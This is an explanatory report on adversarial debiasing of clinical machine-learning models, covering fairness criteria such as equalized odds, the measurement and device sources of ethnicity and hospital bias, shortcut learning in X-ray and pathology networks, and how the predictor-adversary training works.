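# Using adversarial training to reduce hospital and ethnicity bias in clinical machine-learning models

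## What hospital bias and ethnicity bias are, and how they are measured

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease, or will develop one, from facts such as age, blood tests, vital signs or a scan. A model can be accurate on average and still make more mistakes for patients of one ethnic group than another, or at one hospital than another. Researchers call these differences ethnicity bias and hospital bias. One way to reduce them is adversarial debiasing, in which developers train the model (the predictor) against a second neural network (the adversary). The adversary learns to guess the patient's ethnic group or hospital from the predictor's output or internal numbers, and the developers adjust the predictor until the adversary guesses badly.

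### Risks, thresholds and error rates

The prediction models discussed here all output a number between 0 and 1. A clinic also needs a decision threshold so that doctors can act on that number. The model flags patients for further tests or treatment if their score is at or above the threshold.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10%. This is a medical judgement about harms, because it means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every cancer correctly treated with one.

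The test data covered 894 women, 434 of them with cancer. At the 10% threshold ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 and missed 20. Among the 460 women with benign tumours it flagged 164 and cleared 296. These four counts form a confusion table, and the usual rates come from dividing them in different ways:

- The true positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of ill patients whom the model flags: 414 of 434, or 0.95. The false negative rate is the remaining 0.05.
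- The false positive rate is the share of well patients whom the model flags: 164 of 460, or 0.36. Specificity is the remaining 0.64.
- The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who really are well: 296 of 316, or 0.94.

Negative predictive value is the figure a doctor can use at the bedside, before anyone knows who is ill, but it depends heavily on how common the disease is. Nearly half of these women had cancer. If only 5% had been ill, the same true and false positive rates would have raised the negative predictive value above 0.99. A model that flagged nobody would already score 0.95 in that population, so a high value for a rare disease is weak evidence of a good test.

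Two other measures, AUROC and calibration, need no threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model ranks a random ill patient above a random well one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ADNEX scored 0.91. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it at 0.91, even though no woman would then reach the 10% threshold. Calibration, which AUROC does not measure, is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. For example, about a fifth of patients with a predicted risk of 20% should turn out to be ill. ADNEX did less well on calibration, as the data contained 23% more cancers than the sum of its predicted probabilities.

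### Bias as a difference between groups

*An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning* (Yang, Soltan and colleagues, 2023), which debiased a COVID-19 screening model, defines bias as a difference in a model's performance between subgroups. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition that explicitly includes calibration. In this report, bias has a narrower meaning, a difference in error rates between groups, because the main fairness criteria compare error rates.

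This definition covers only the difference itself, not its cause or whether anyone is to blame. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (2025) adds that not all differences in performance carry equal ethical weight. The definition also applies unchanged to hospitals. A hospital is not a disadvantaged group in the usual sense, but its patients bear the consequences if the model errs more often there.

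In a hypothetical example, a screening test covers two ethnic groups, A with 1,000 patients and B with 200. The illness it screens for is twice as common in B.

| | A, ill | A, well | B, ill | B, well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 180 | 30 | 48 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 720 | 10 | 112 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 40 | 160 |

The true positive rate is 0.90 in A and 0.75 in B, and the false positive rate is 0.20 in A and 0.30 in B. The model is therefore more likely to miss ill patients in B and to raise false alarms for well ones. The differences, 0.15 and 0.10, are the fairness gaps. The pooled data don't reveal these gaps. Their true positive rate of 0.86 and false positive rate of 0.22 are closer to A's rates because A supplies most of the patients.

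Whether a gap in false negative rates or false positive rates matters more depends on what a positive result means. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, compared false negative rates for chest X-ray models that predicted a disease, since a missed disease delays treatment. For models that predicted "No Finding", where a positive result means that the patient looks healthy, they compared false positive rates, because the false positive is then the dangerous error.

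### Equalized odds and demographic parity

A fairness criterion states which quantities ought to match across groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced the one that most concerns adversarial debiasing in medicine, equalized odds. Write Y for the patient's true state (1 if ill, 0 if well), Ŷ for the model's decision (1 if it flags the patient) and A for the protected attribute, the label on which the predictor should not depend. For two groups, 0 and 1, equalized odds requires

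P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

The equation requires both groups to have the same true positive rate (y = 1) and the same false positive rate (y = 0). An ill patient then has the same chance of being detected in either group, and a well patient has the same chance of a false alarm. So once we know whether a patient is ill, the flag gives no further information about the patient's group.

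Some studies require only equal true positive rates, which Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) applies this criterion to a calculator for urinary tract infections in children. Under it, children who have an infection should be equally likely to get a high-risk prediction whatever their race.

Demographic parity leaves the true state out altogether:

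P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Demographic parity requires the test to flag the same share of each group. The invented test fails because it flags 27% of A and 39% of B. Suppose its developers equalize the error rates, so that B also has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.20. The test would then flag 36 ill and 32 well patients in B, or 34% of the group. It would satisfy equalized odds but still fail demographic parity, because more people in B are ill. Even a perfectly accurate test would fail, since it would flag 10% of A and 20% of B. To pass, it would have to miss ill patients in B or flag well patients in A.

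Hardt and colleagues make this objection in general form and add that a model can satisfy demographic parity by selecting people accurately in one group and inaccurately in the other, as long as it selects the same percentage of each. This can easily happen when one group has supplied little training data. Demographic parity is therefore a poor target for a screening test when true rates of illness differ between groups.

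Equalized odds also has weaknesses. It is calculated from recorded diagnoses, so if doctors have missed the disease more often in one group, the error rates are wrong. A model that flags nobody satisfies it, so a fairness figure means little without an accuracy figure. A model can also satisfy it at one threshold and not at another, unless the risk score is independent of group among patients with the disease and among those without it. A score that is well calibrated within each group will generally violate it. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023) notes that no single criterion is generally accepted, and reports calibration, AUROC, error rates and predictive values separately for each group.

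### Summarising more than two groups

With five ethnic groups, there are ten pairwise gaps for each error rate. Yang, Soltan and colleagues summarize these gaps as the standard deviation of the rate across the groups (the "spread"). They compute one spread for true positive rates and another for false positive rates, and equalized odds holds when both are zero.

Suppose the five true positive rates are 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.88, and the squared distances from it add up to 0.013. Dividing by five and taking the square root gives a spread of 0.051. Dividing by four instead, as statisticians do when they treat the values as a sample, gives 0.057. Published formulas do not always show the divisor, so a small difference between two papers' spreads may come only from the choice of divisor.

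The spread counts every group equally, whatever its size, and does not identify the group that fares worst. Some researchers prefer the difference between the best and worst groups, which is 0.15 here. *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care* (2026) calculates that difference for both true and false positive rates and reports the larger. It also reports the lowest true positive rate divided by the highest (0.84 in this example), but warns that such ratios are unstable when small groups contain few ill patients.

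Small groups also distort the spread. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that the spread overstates the true differences between groups, because each group's measured rate contains chance error, which pushes the rates apart even when the model treats every group alike. On average, the measured variance (the square of the spread, with the divisor of four) equals the true variance plus the mean of the groups' sampling variances.

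The correction can be large when groups are small. If each of the five groups had only 40 ill patients, chance would contribute about 0.0026 to a measured variance of 0.0033, and subtracting it would cut the spread from 0.057 to about 0.026. With 400 ill patients per group, the spread would barely change. When Lum and colleagues applied a similar correction to an income-prediction model, an apparently clear difference in true positive rates between racial groups was no longer distinguishable from zero. The two-group example above calls for the same caution, because B has just 40 ill patients and the gap of 0.15 is only about twice its standard error.

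A measured drop in spread is still some evidence, because two models tested on the same patients share much of the chance error. But a change in the third decimal place is weak evidence when each group has only a few dozen ill patients.

### Where adversarial debiasing fits

Methods for reducing bias can intervene at three stages. Pre-processing changes the data, for instance by giving more weight to patients from a small group. In-processing changes the training, either by penalising unequal treatment or by using an adversary, as adversarial debiasing does. Post-processing changes how a finished model's outputs are used. Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method sets a separate threshold for each group, with some randomisation where necessary.

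Early medical studies rarely used an adversary. Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed 35 healthcare studies published up to November 2022 and found only two that did. Ten studies changed the data, nine the training and eight the outputs, while 21 altered the model's design at an earlier stage, for example by leaving ethnicity out of the inputs. These counts overlap because some studies combined several methods. Most studies reported success, but each used its own standard, and none had tested its method in a working clinic.

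"Adversarial training" more often means a defence against tampered inputs than a way to reduce bias, and *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) uses it in that more common sense. An attacker can make tiny, calculated changes to a mammogram that lead a classifier to the wrong diagnosis. To guard against this, developers search during training for the small change to each image that most increases the classifier's error, then train the classifier to classify the altered image correctly. This method shares with adversarial debiasing only the general idea of training against an opponent. It has no second network that predicts anything about the patient, and it is unrelated to equalized odds.

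### Testing at the same hospitals or at a new one

A fairness result also depends on where the test patients came from. The easiest test is a random split, in which developers pool the records of several hospitals, set aside perhaps a fifth of the patients for testing and train on the rest. The two sets contain different patients from the same hospitals. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object to calling the sets independent, because they come from the same source. Developers can instead test on a held-out hospital, which supplies no training data. Its patients, equipment and recording habits may all differ from those the model learned from.

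When measuring hospital bias, it is critical whether a model is tested on a random split or at held-out hospitals. If a model is debiased across four hospitals, a random split of their data can show whether its error rates at those hospitals have moved closer together, but not how it will perform at a fifth. Yang, Soltan and colleagues tested their ethnicity-debiased model at held-out hospitals but their hospital-debiased model on a random split, so only the ethnicity result is evidence of performance at new hospitals.

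Developers can get both kinds of information from one dataset by leaving out each hospital or region in turn, training on the others, and testing on the one left out. Collins and colleagues recommend this and give the example of a model for predicting deterioration in COVID-19 patients, built on 74,944 people in nine UK regions. Its AUROC in the omitted region stayed between 0.75 and 0.77. This suggests that the model ranked patients about equally well across regions, but it doesn't show whether the error rates for each ethnic group were also stable.

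Tests on outside data remain uncommon. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 516 studies of AI for diagnostic imaging, fewer than 6% of which included such a test.

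## Which differences in health, care and measurement create the bias

A model can make different errors for different ethnic groups and hospitals even if its inputs include neither ethnicity nor hospital. The COVID-19 screening model of Yang and colleagues used six vital signs and 20 blood results, including oxygen saturation, neutrophil count and creatinine. These measurements vary with both ethnicity and hospital. Ancestry shifts the normal range of some tests, some devices are less accurate on dark skin, and hospitals differ in the patients they admit, the machines they use and the people they test.

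### Three ways in which groups can differ

*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) sorts the causes of bias in medical images into differences in prevalence, presentation and annotation. The same scheme fits blood tests and vital signs.

The protected attribute is still A. Z is the patient's true condition, which nobody observes directly, and Y is now the label in the dataset, such as a recorded diagnosis. The image consists of D, the features that the disease causes, and G, the features that come from belonging to a group. In a photograph of a skin lesion, D is the lesion and G is the colour of the surrounding skin. If the protected attribute is the hospital, G includes marks left by its scanner settings.

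Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, used the scheme to prove limits on what removing group information can achieve. They call a dataset unbiased if

P(Y | D) = P(Y | D, G).

In an unbiased dataset, skin colour adds nothing to the prediction once the model has the lesion. If the equation fails, G helps to predict the label, and standard training rewards a model for using it. There are three basic ways for it to fail:

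- Prevalence: P(Z | A = 0) ≠ P(Z | A = 1). The disease is more common in one group.
- Presentation: P(D | Z, A = 0) ≠ P(D | Z, A = 1). The same disease looks different in the two groups.
- Annotation: P(Y | Z, A = 0) ≠ P(Y | Z, A = 1). The same disease gets a different label.

None of these differences is necessarily unfair. Alzheimer's disease is more common in old age, so a model that reads brain scans should use signs of age. But if patients of one race have trouble getting appointments at a skin clinic, the clinic's records will misrepresent how common skin cancer is in each group. Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the difference would persist in an unbiased setting where the model might be used. Answering that requires knowing how the difference arose, which can't be learned from the data alone because the two examples produce the same statistical pattern.

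### When a disease is more common in one group

A difference in prevalence can create a fairness gap without any error in the data. In the invented screening test described earlier, 10% of group A and 20% of group B were ill. Suppose that a scan shows a shadow in half of all ill patients and a tenth of all well ones, in both groups alike. By Bayes' rule, the risk for a patient with a shadow is

- in A: (0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90) = 0.36
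- in B: (0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80) = 0.56

Both figures are correct. But if the decision threshold is 40%, a model that can tell the groups apart will flag everyone in B who has a shadow and nobody in A. Its true positive rate is 0.50 in B and its false positive rate is 0.10, while both rates are zero in A. The model therefore violates equalized odds even though it is perfectly calibrated in each group.

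Hospitals differ in prevalence because they differ in case mix, the kinds of patients they treat. In the four cohorts on which Yang and colleagues tested their ethnicity-debiased model, the share of patients with COVID-19 ranged from 4.3% in Birmingham to 12.2% in Bedfordshire. Some of that difference probably reflects the stage of the epidemic, because the Birmingham records cover December 2019 to October 2020 and the Bedfordshire records cover January to March 2021. A model that learned to recognise Bedfordshire patients and predict a higher risk for them would therefore be relying partly on when the records were collected.

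### When the same condition looks different

As an example of differences in how disease presents, Jones and colleagues describe two regions that refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease. The disease then looks more advanced in the region that refers later. A model trained on data from both regions can learn to identify each region from the marks its scanners leave on the images, and apply a different rule to each. Those rules will fail once the referral policies change.

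Unequal measurement has a similar effect. The average error E(X − T), where X is a reading and T the true value, differs between groups. The best-documented case is the pulse oximeter, which estimates the oxygen saturation of the blood by passing light through a finger. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five oximeter models that the NHS had supplied to COVID-19 patients at home. They compared the readings with the oxygen saturation of arterial blood in 903 critically ill adults in 24 English intensive care units. At the same true saturation, the five devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on average for a patient with dark skin than for one with light skin.

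This small difference matters because many patients have values close to the cut-off for low oxygen. Martin and colleagues found that, among patients whose true saturation was 92% or less, readings above 94% were up to 35 percentage points more common in those with darker skin. False alarms were less common with darker skin. So the device alone makes the rates of missed cases and false alarms differ by skin tone, before any model uses its readings.

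The mechanism is probably optical. Experiments on live pigs in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* showed that pigment makes the red-light signal respond less to changes in oxygen. Hospital records show the same pattern by race. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, the oximeter read normal despite low arterial oxygen in 9.6% of measurements for Black children and 5.8% for White children. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* reports a similar difference among US veterans on general wards. But race is only a rough proxy for skin tone, so the English study is better evidence of the size of the error.

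The normal level of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria, differs between ethnic groups even when it is measured accurately. *The Duffy-null genotype and risk of infection* (Legge, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) examined 7,644 people of Black African or Caribbean ethnicity in UK Biobank, a large study of British volunteers. About 83% had the Duffy-null genotype, a gene variant that protects against one of the malaria parasites. It also appears to make neutrophils move from the blood into the tissues, where a blood test doesn't count them. The mean count was 2.82 billion per litre in people with the genotype and 4.43 billion in those without it. Counts were below 2.0 billion, the usual lower limit of normal in the UK, in 21% of people with the genotype and 1% of those without it.

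The size of this shift varies between cohorts. *Establishing Reference Intervals for White Blood Cell and Absolute Neutrophil Counts* reports a median neutrophil count of only 1.45 billion per litre among its 122 Duffy-null participants, nearly all of them African American. A single correction for Black patients would therefore be wrong for many of them.

Ethnicity can also enter the data through the formula used to estimate kidney function. Laboratories measure creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, and use it with age and sex to calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR). A widely used 2009 formula, CKD-EPI, multiplied the result by 1.159 for patients recorded as Black; its 2021 revision dropped the multiplier. Under the old formula, two patients of the same age and sex with identical creatinine could have different eGFRs if only one was recorded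 as Black. A model that receives both creatinine and eGFR, as the COVID-19 model did, might therefore be able to infer something about recorded race. It might also learn something about the hospital if laboratories changed formula at different times.

Differences between blood analysers can also help a network tell hospitals apart. Yang and colleagues list analyser brand as one difference between hospitals. If one hospital's brand reads potassium slightly high, all its patients' potassium results will be shifted by a small amount. The shift is too small to matter to a doctor, but a network can combine many such shifts. When the researchers plotted their COVID-positive patients in two dimensions, with similar records close together, some of the Oxford patients formed a separate cluster. Part of that hospital group's data was therefore distinctive, but the plot doesn't identify the cause or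 show that all four hospital groups could be separated.

### When the same condition gets a different label

In many large X-ray datasets, software extracts the labels from radiologists' written reports. Jones and colleagues imagine software that works better on English reports than on Spanish ones. Patients whose radiologists write in Spanish would then get more wrong labels, and an image model trained on those labels would learn the errors.

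Missed diagnoses distort the measured error rates and can hide a fairness gap completely. Suppose doctors diagnose 90% of the ill patients in one group and 60% in another. A model that reproduces their records perfectly will show no fairness gap when tested against those records, although it misses 10% of the ill patients in the first group and 40% in the second.

In the best-known real case, some US health programmes used predicted healthcare costs to decide who needed extra care. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) revisited this case in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*. The models predicted their label, cost, accurately and equally well for Black and White patients. But cost was a poor measure of need because the health system had historically underserved Black patients, who therefore tended to be sicker than White patients with the same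 costs.

Gulamali and colleagues devised a measure, AEquity, that estimates how many patients a small network needs to learn each group's data. They applied it to 1,024 patients, 3% of the data. Among patients in the high-risk category by total cost, the estimates for the two races differed by a factor of about 1.4, a sign that the category contained different kinds of patients. When they instead defined risk by the number of active chronic conditions, the estimates no longer clearly differed.

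A hospital's labels often depend on its testing policy. In the first wave of COVID-19, hospitals did not test everyone, and the standard test caught only about 80 to 90% of infections. Some infected patients therefore had no positive result, and their number depended on whom each hospital chose to test. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem when training their ethnicity model by using negative cases from before the pandemic. This made the labels reliable, but anything else that changed at the Oxford hospitals between the two periods, such as an analyser or a recording habit, would also separate positive cases from negative ones.

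Reference ranges can make a label depend on both hospital and ancestry. According to *The Duffy-null phenotype in Saudi Arabia*, the normal range for Duffy-null blood donors in Jazan Province starts at 1.14 billion neutrophils per litre, but local laboratories set the lower limit at 2.5 billion. In a four-country study, such local ranges classified 50.9% of the Saudi participants as below normal. If a dataset took its "low neutrophils" label from laboratory flags, a donor with 2.2 billion per litre would be labelled abnormal in Jazan but normal in Britain.

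### Missing data and small groups

Doctors order tests for a reason, so a missing result can carry information. The problem arises when equally ill patients have different chances of being tested, that is, when P(M = 1 | Z, A = 0) ≠ P(M = 1 | Z, A = 1), where M = 1 means that a result is missing. Yang and colleagues left out blood-clotting and blood-gas tests, partly because hospitals do not perform them on everyone. They filled the remaining gaps with the median of the whole population, which is a common method. But if one hospital rarely measures bilirubin, most of its patients will then have exactly the same bilirubin value, which a network can easily learn to recognise. The researchers warn that the pattern of gaps may reflect differences in practice.

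Under-representation works through the training objective. A model under standard training minimises its average loss (the penalty for wrong predictions), which is a weighted sum over the groups:

L = Σ P(A = a) × L(a),

where L(a) is the average loss in group a. Among the pre-pandemic patients in the COVID-19 study, 81.7% were White, 2.4% South Asian, 1.2% Black and 0.25% Chinese. If the loss were equal in all groups and then doubled for Chinese patients, the total would rise by only a quarter of one percent, so training has little reason to prevent it. Positive cases were scarcer still. The training data contained 480 from White patients, 25 from Black patients and 22 from South Asian patients.

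More data from the small group can help here, but it won't fix a bad label. Including ten times as many Black patients would not have made cost a fair measure of need. Gulamali and colleagues therefore use their measure to decide whether to collect data from more patients or choose another outcome.

### Networks can read race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that neural networks can predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, although radiologists had generally assumed that X-rays do not reveal it. They tested the networks on images from the training datasets and from others. The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

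The researchers then tested possible explanations for the result. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and the diagnoses with no more than 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Removing the information about bone density made little difference. A ninth of the image was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole, so the signal was not confined to one place. Networks could still predict race after filtering that left no anatomy visible to a human eye, although blurring the images cut the AUROC to between 0.64 and 0.72. They also succeeded when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine, so they were not just recognising the hospital and guessing race from that.

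Nobody has identified the feature or features responsible, and the finding is weaker for some kinds of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately, and less accurately still at other institutions. The experiments suggest that the networks relied on known differences between the patient populations. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) compared 11 combinations of dataset and patient group. Networks separated White from non-White patients in two chest X-ray datasets with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.95, but separated men from women in photographs of the retina with an AUROC of only 0.64.

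Jones and Glocker explain why this matters with the law of total probability. For an image x,

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, a) × P(a | x).

The term P(a | x) is the probability that the patient belongs to group a, given the image. If the image reveals the group, this term is close to 1 for the right group and 0 for the others, and the model can use a separate rule for each group. Otherwise, the model has to apply one blended rule to everybody. A blended rule can protect a group whose patients are mislabelled, because that group can still benefit from the correct labels of the other. Jones and Glocker relabelled a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy and found no significant loss of accuracy in datasets where the AUROC for recognising the group was below 0.9. Above that level, the mislabelled group lost more and more accuracy, while the other group was mostly unharmed.

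### Networks recognise the hospital too

The classic study of hospital bias is *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). At the time, developers had built many networks for reading X-rays but had hardly tested them at other hospitals. Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept 3,807 X-rays from Indiana to test the networks on a hospital system not used in training.

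In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2% of images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% in the NIH data. Part of this difference comes from case mix, because most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Annotation probably explains another part, because the program that labelled the Mount Sinai reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility. In a check on 122 reports, the program also wrongly marked pneumonia as present in 7 of the 81 reports without it. Zech and colleagues could not separate the two causes.

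A network trained on data from Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUROC of 0.93 on new patients from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.81 within Mount Sinai and 0.73 within NIH. In Indiana, which was not in its training data, it scored 0.82. The combined figure was higher because it included comparisons between patients from different hospitals. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others from NIH. If one patient with pneumonia and one without were picked at random, nearly three quarters of the time the first would be from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone therefore gave an AUROC of 0.86.

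A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. Technicians place a small metal marker on the patient to show left and right, and its appearance differed between hospitals, but most other regions of the image could also be used to identify the hospital. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish the emergency department from the inpatient wards with no errors. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

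Zech and colleagues tested whether the pneumonia network used the hospital to make its predictions, since recognizing the hospital doesn't by itself show this. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the division of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
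|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The more the hospitals differed, the better the network performed on its home data. In Indiana it seemed to get worse, falling from 0.73 to 0.64, but the data there included only 39 images with pneumonia, so the fall could be chance. The widening gap between home and outside performance is much clearer, and it is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut.

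Much larger and newer networks have the same weakness. A pathology foundation model is a network trained on huge numbers of tissue images, usually without labels, so that other developers can build diagnostic tools on its representation. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, so each medical centre's images have a characteristic look. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten such models on 2,000 image patches from five centres and five cancer types, and found that all ten strongly encoded the centre. A simple classifier trained on the representation from one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy, the highest of the ten. The same kind of classifier identified the cancer type with only 83% accuracy.

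To compare the two influences, de Jong and colleagues defined a robustness index. For each patch, they found the 50 other patches with the most similar representations and counted how many shared its cancer type and how many shared its centre. The index is the first count divided by the second, each added up over all patches:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre).

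An index above 1 means that similar representations share a cancer type more often than they share a centre. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, with 1.2; Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A representation that encoded neither cancer type nor centre would also score about 1 on this dataset, so the index is informative only alongside the accuracy figures.

The researchers also classified each patch by the cancer type of its nearest neighbours and, when the answer was wrong, checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. With five centres, a fifth should have come from the patch's own centre by chance. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did. The centre therefore affected the classifications themselves, at least with this simple method. Developers have tried several ways of removing such hospital signatures, including adversarial debiasing.

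### Shortcuts, medical information and an input that is both

A shortcut, such as the metal marker on an X-ray, predicts the label in the training data but has no stable medical link to it. *Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) describes one that links hospital and ethnicity. A breast cancer algorithm picked up the staining pattern of a site that had more Black patients than the others, and its output reflected ethnicity instead of tumour biology.

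Some features, such as the chest drains that Zech and colleagues mention, are harder to classify. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so a drain predicts a collapsed lung at any hospital. A test at a held-out hospital would therefore not reveal that a model relied on drains. Such a model would be of little use, because patients with drains already have their diagnosis.

The neutrophil count reflects ancestry, but it is also a useful medical measurement. In UK Biobank participants without the Duffy-null genotype, Legge and colleagues found that a count between 1.0 and 1.5 billion per litre was associated with a 25% higher rate of infection than a normal count. The genotype itself lowers the count but did not raise the rate of infection (rate ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.13). Duffy-null people with counts between 1.5 and 2.0 billion had no more infections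 than those with normal counts, but too few had counts below 1.5 billion for a firm conclusion.

Viral infections can also lower the count, so a COVID-19 model might reasonably treat a low value as a warning sign. Doing so for everyone would raise more false alarms for Duffy-null patients, while ignoring the count would lose information about every patient. The model could also infer a patient's likely ancestry from other inputs and judge the count against the appropriate range, but it would then have to encode the attribute that adversarial debiasing is meant to hide.

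The best solution would be to give the model a patient's Duffy test result, where one exists. The Saudi review likewise recommends basing reference ranges on Duffy status rather than population labels. Ethnicity is a rough substitute, since 17% of Black participants in UK Biobank did not have the genotype and 14% of people who had it reported another ethnicity.

A model can also encode a patient's group without using it. Imagine a representation with just two numbers, r₁ for the size of a lesion and r₂ for the patient's race, and a final layer that calculates the risk score as

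score = 2 × r₁ + 0 × r₂.

A probe, a new classifier trained on this representation, could predict race perfectly from r₂, even though changing r₂ would never change the score. Wang and colleagues built such a probe by freezing a network trained to find disease, replacing its last layer and training the new layer to predict race, age or sex. A successful probe shows that the information is available. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the association between group and disease, as Zech and colleagues did, or trace the model's errors back to the group, as de Jong and colleagues did. Encoding is still a reasonable warning sign, since chest X-ray models that encode demographic groups more strongly also tend to have larger fairness gaps.

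## An adversary that reads the model's predictions

In the simpler form of adversarial debiasing, the adversary receives only the predicted risks from the predictor. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) describes the version that software libraries such as Fairlearn now implement. Yang and colleagues adapted it for their COVID-19 screening model.

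### One round of training

Training repeats four steps, each time on a new batch of patients:

1. The predictor outputs a risk for each patient. Its loss, L_P, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the patient's true diagnosis.
2. The adversary receives each risk together with the true diagnosis, and outputs a probability for each group. Its loss, L_A, is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the patient's true group. (The subscript A stands for adversary.)
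3. The training program adjusts the adversary's weights to lower L_A.
4. It then adjusts the predictor's weights to lower L_P and raise L_A. In the simplest version, this means lowering L_P − αL_A, where the number α sets how much debiasing counts relative to accuracy.

The adversary gets the predicted risk rather than the yes-or-no flag, because training needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the predictor's weights. This also makes the target stricter, because equalized odds then has to hold at every threshold, as Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues (2019) point out in *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*. Their adversary receives the logit of the risk r, ln(r/(1 − r)), which spreads out the small risks typical of a rare disease.

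The developers discard the adversary after training, so a hospital that uses the predictor doesn't have to supply the patient's group or a diagnosis it doesn't yet know.

### Why the adversary needs the diagnosis

After its developers equalize the error rates, the hypothetical screening test described earlier flags 90 ill and 180 well patients in group A, and 36 ill and 32 well patients in group B.

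Suppose the adversary sees only the flag. Group B makes up 20% of the flagged patients and 15% of the others, so the flag still helps the adversary guess the group. Training would keep changing the predictor until the two percentages matched, a condition called demographic parity.

Suppose the adversary also sees the diagnosis. Among ill patients, B makes up 29% of those flagged and 29% of those not flagged. Among well patients, both figures are 15%. Once the adversary knows the diagnosis, the flag doesn't help it tell which patients are in B. The predictor has reached equalized odds, so training against this adversary would not change it further.

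Zhang and colleagues prove the general result using entropy, the lowest average loss that an adversary can reach with given information. If it knows only the share p of each group, that loss is

H(A) = −Σ p × ln(p),

where A is the protected attribute. Write R for the predicted risk and Y for the diagnosis. An adversary that sees only the risk can reach H(A | R), which is below H(A) unless the risk is independent of the group. An adversary that sees both can reach H(A | R, Y), which is below H(A | Y) unless the risk is independent of the group among ill patients and among well ones. So a predictor that holds a strong adversary at H(A) satisfies demographic parity, and one that holds it at H(A | Y) satisfies equalized odds.

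These differences in loss can be very small. In the original invented test, with gaps of 0.15 in true positive rates and 0.10 in false positive rates, H(A | Y) is 0.445. An adversary that also used the flags would reach 0.439, which is only about 1% lower, even though gaps of this size would matter a great deal to patients.

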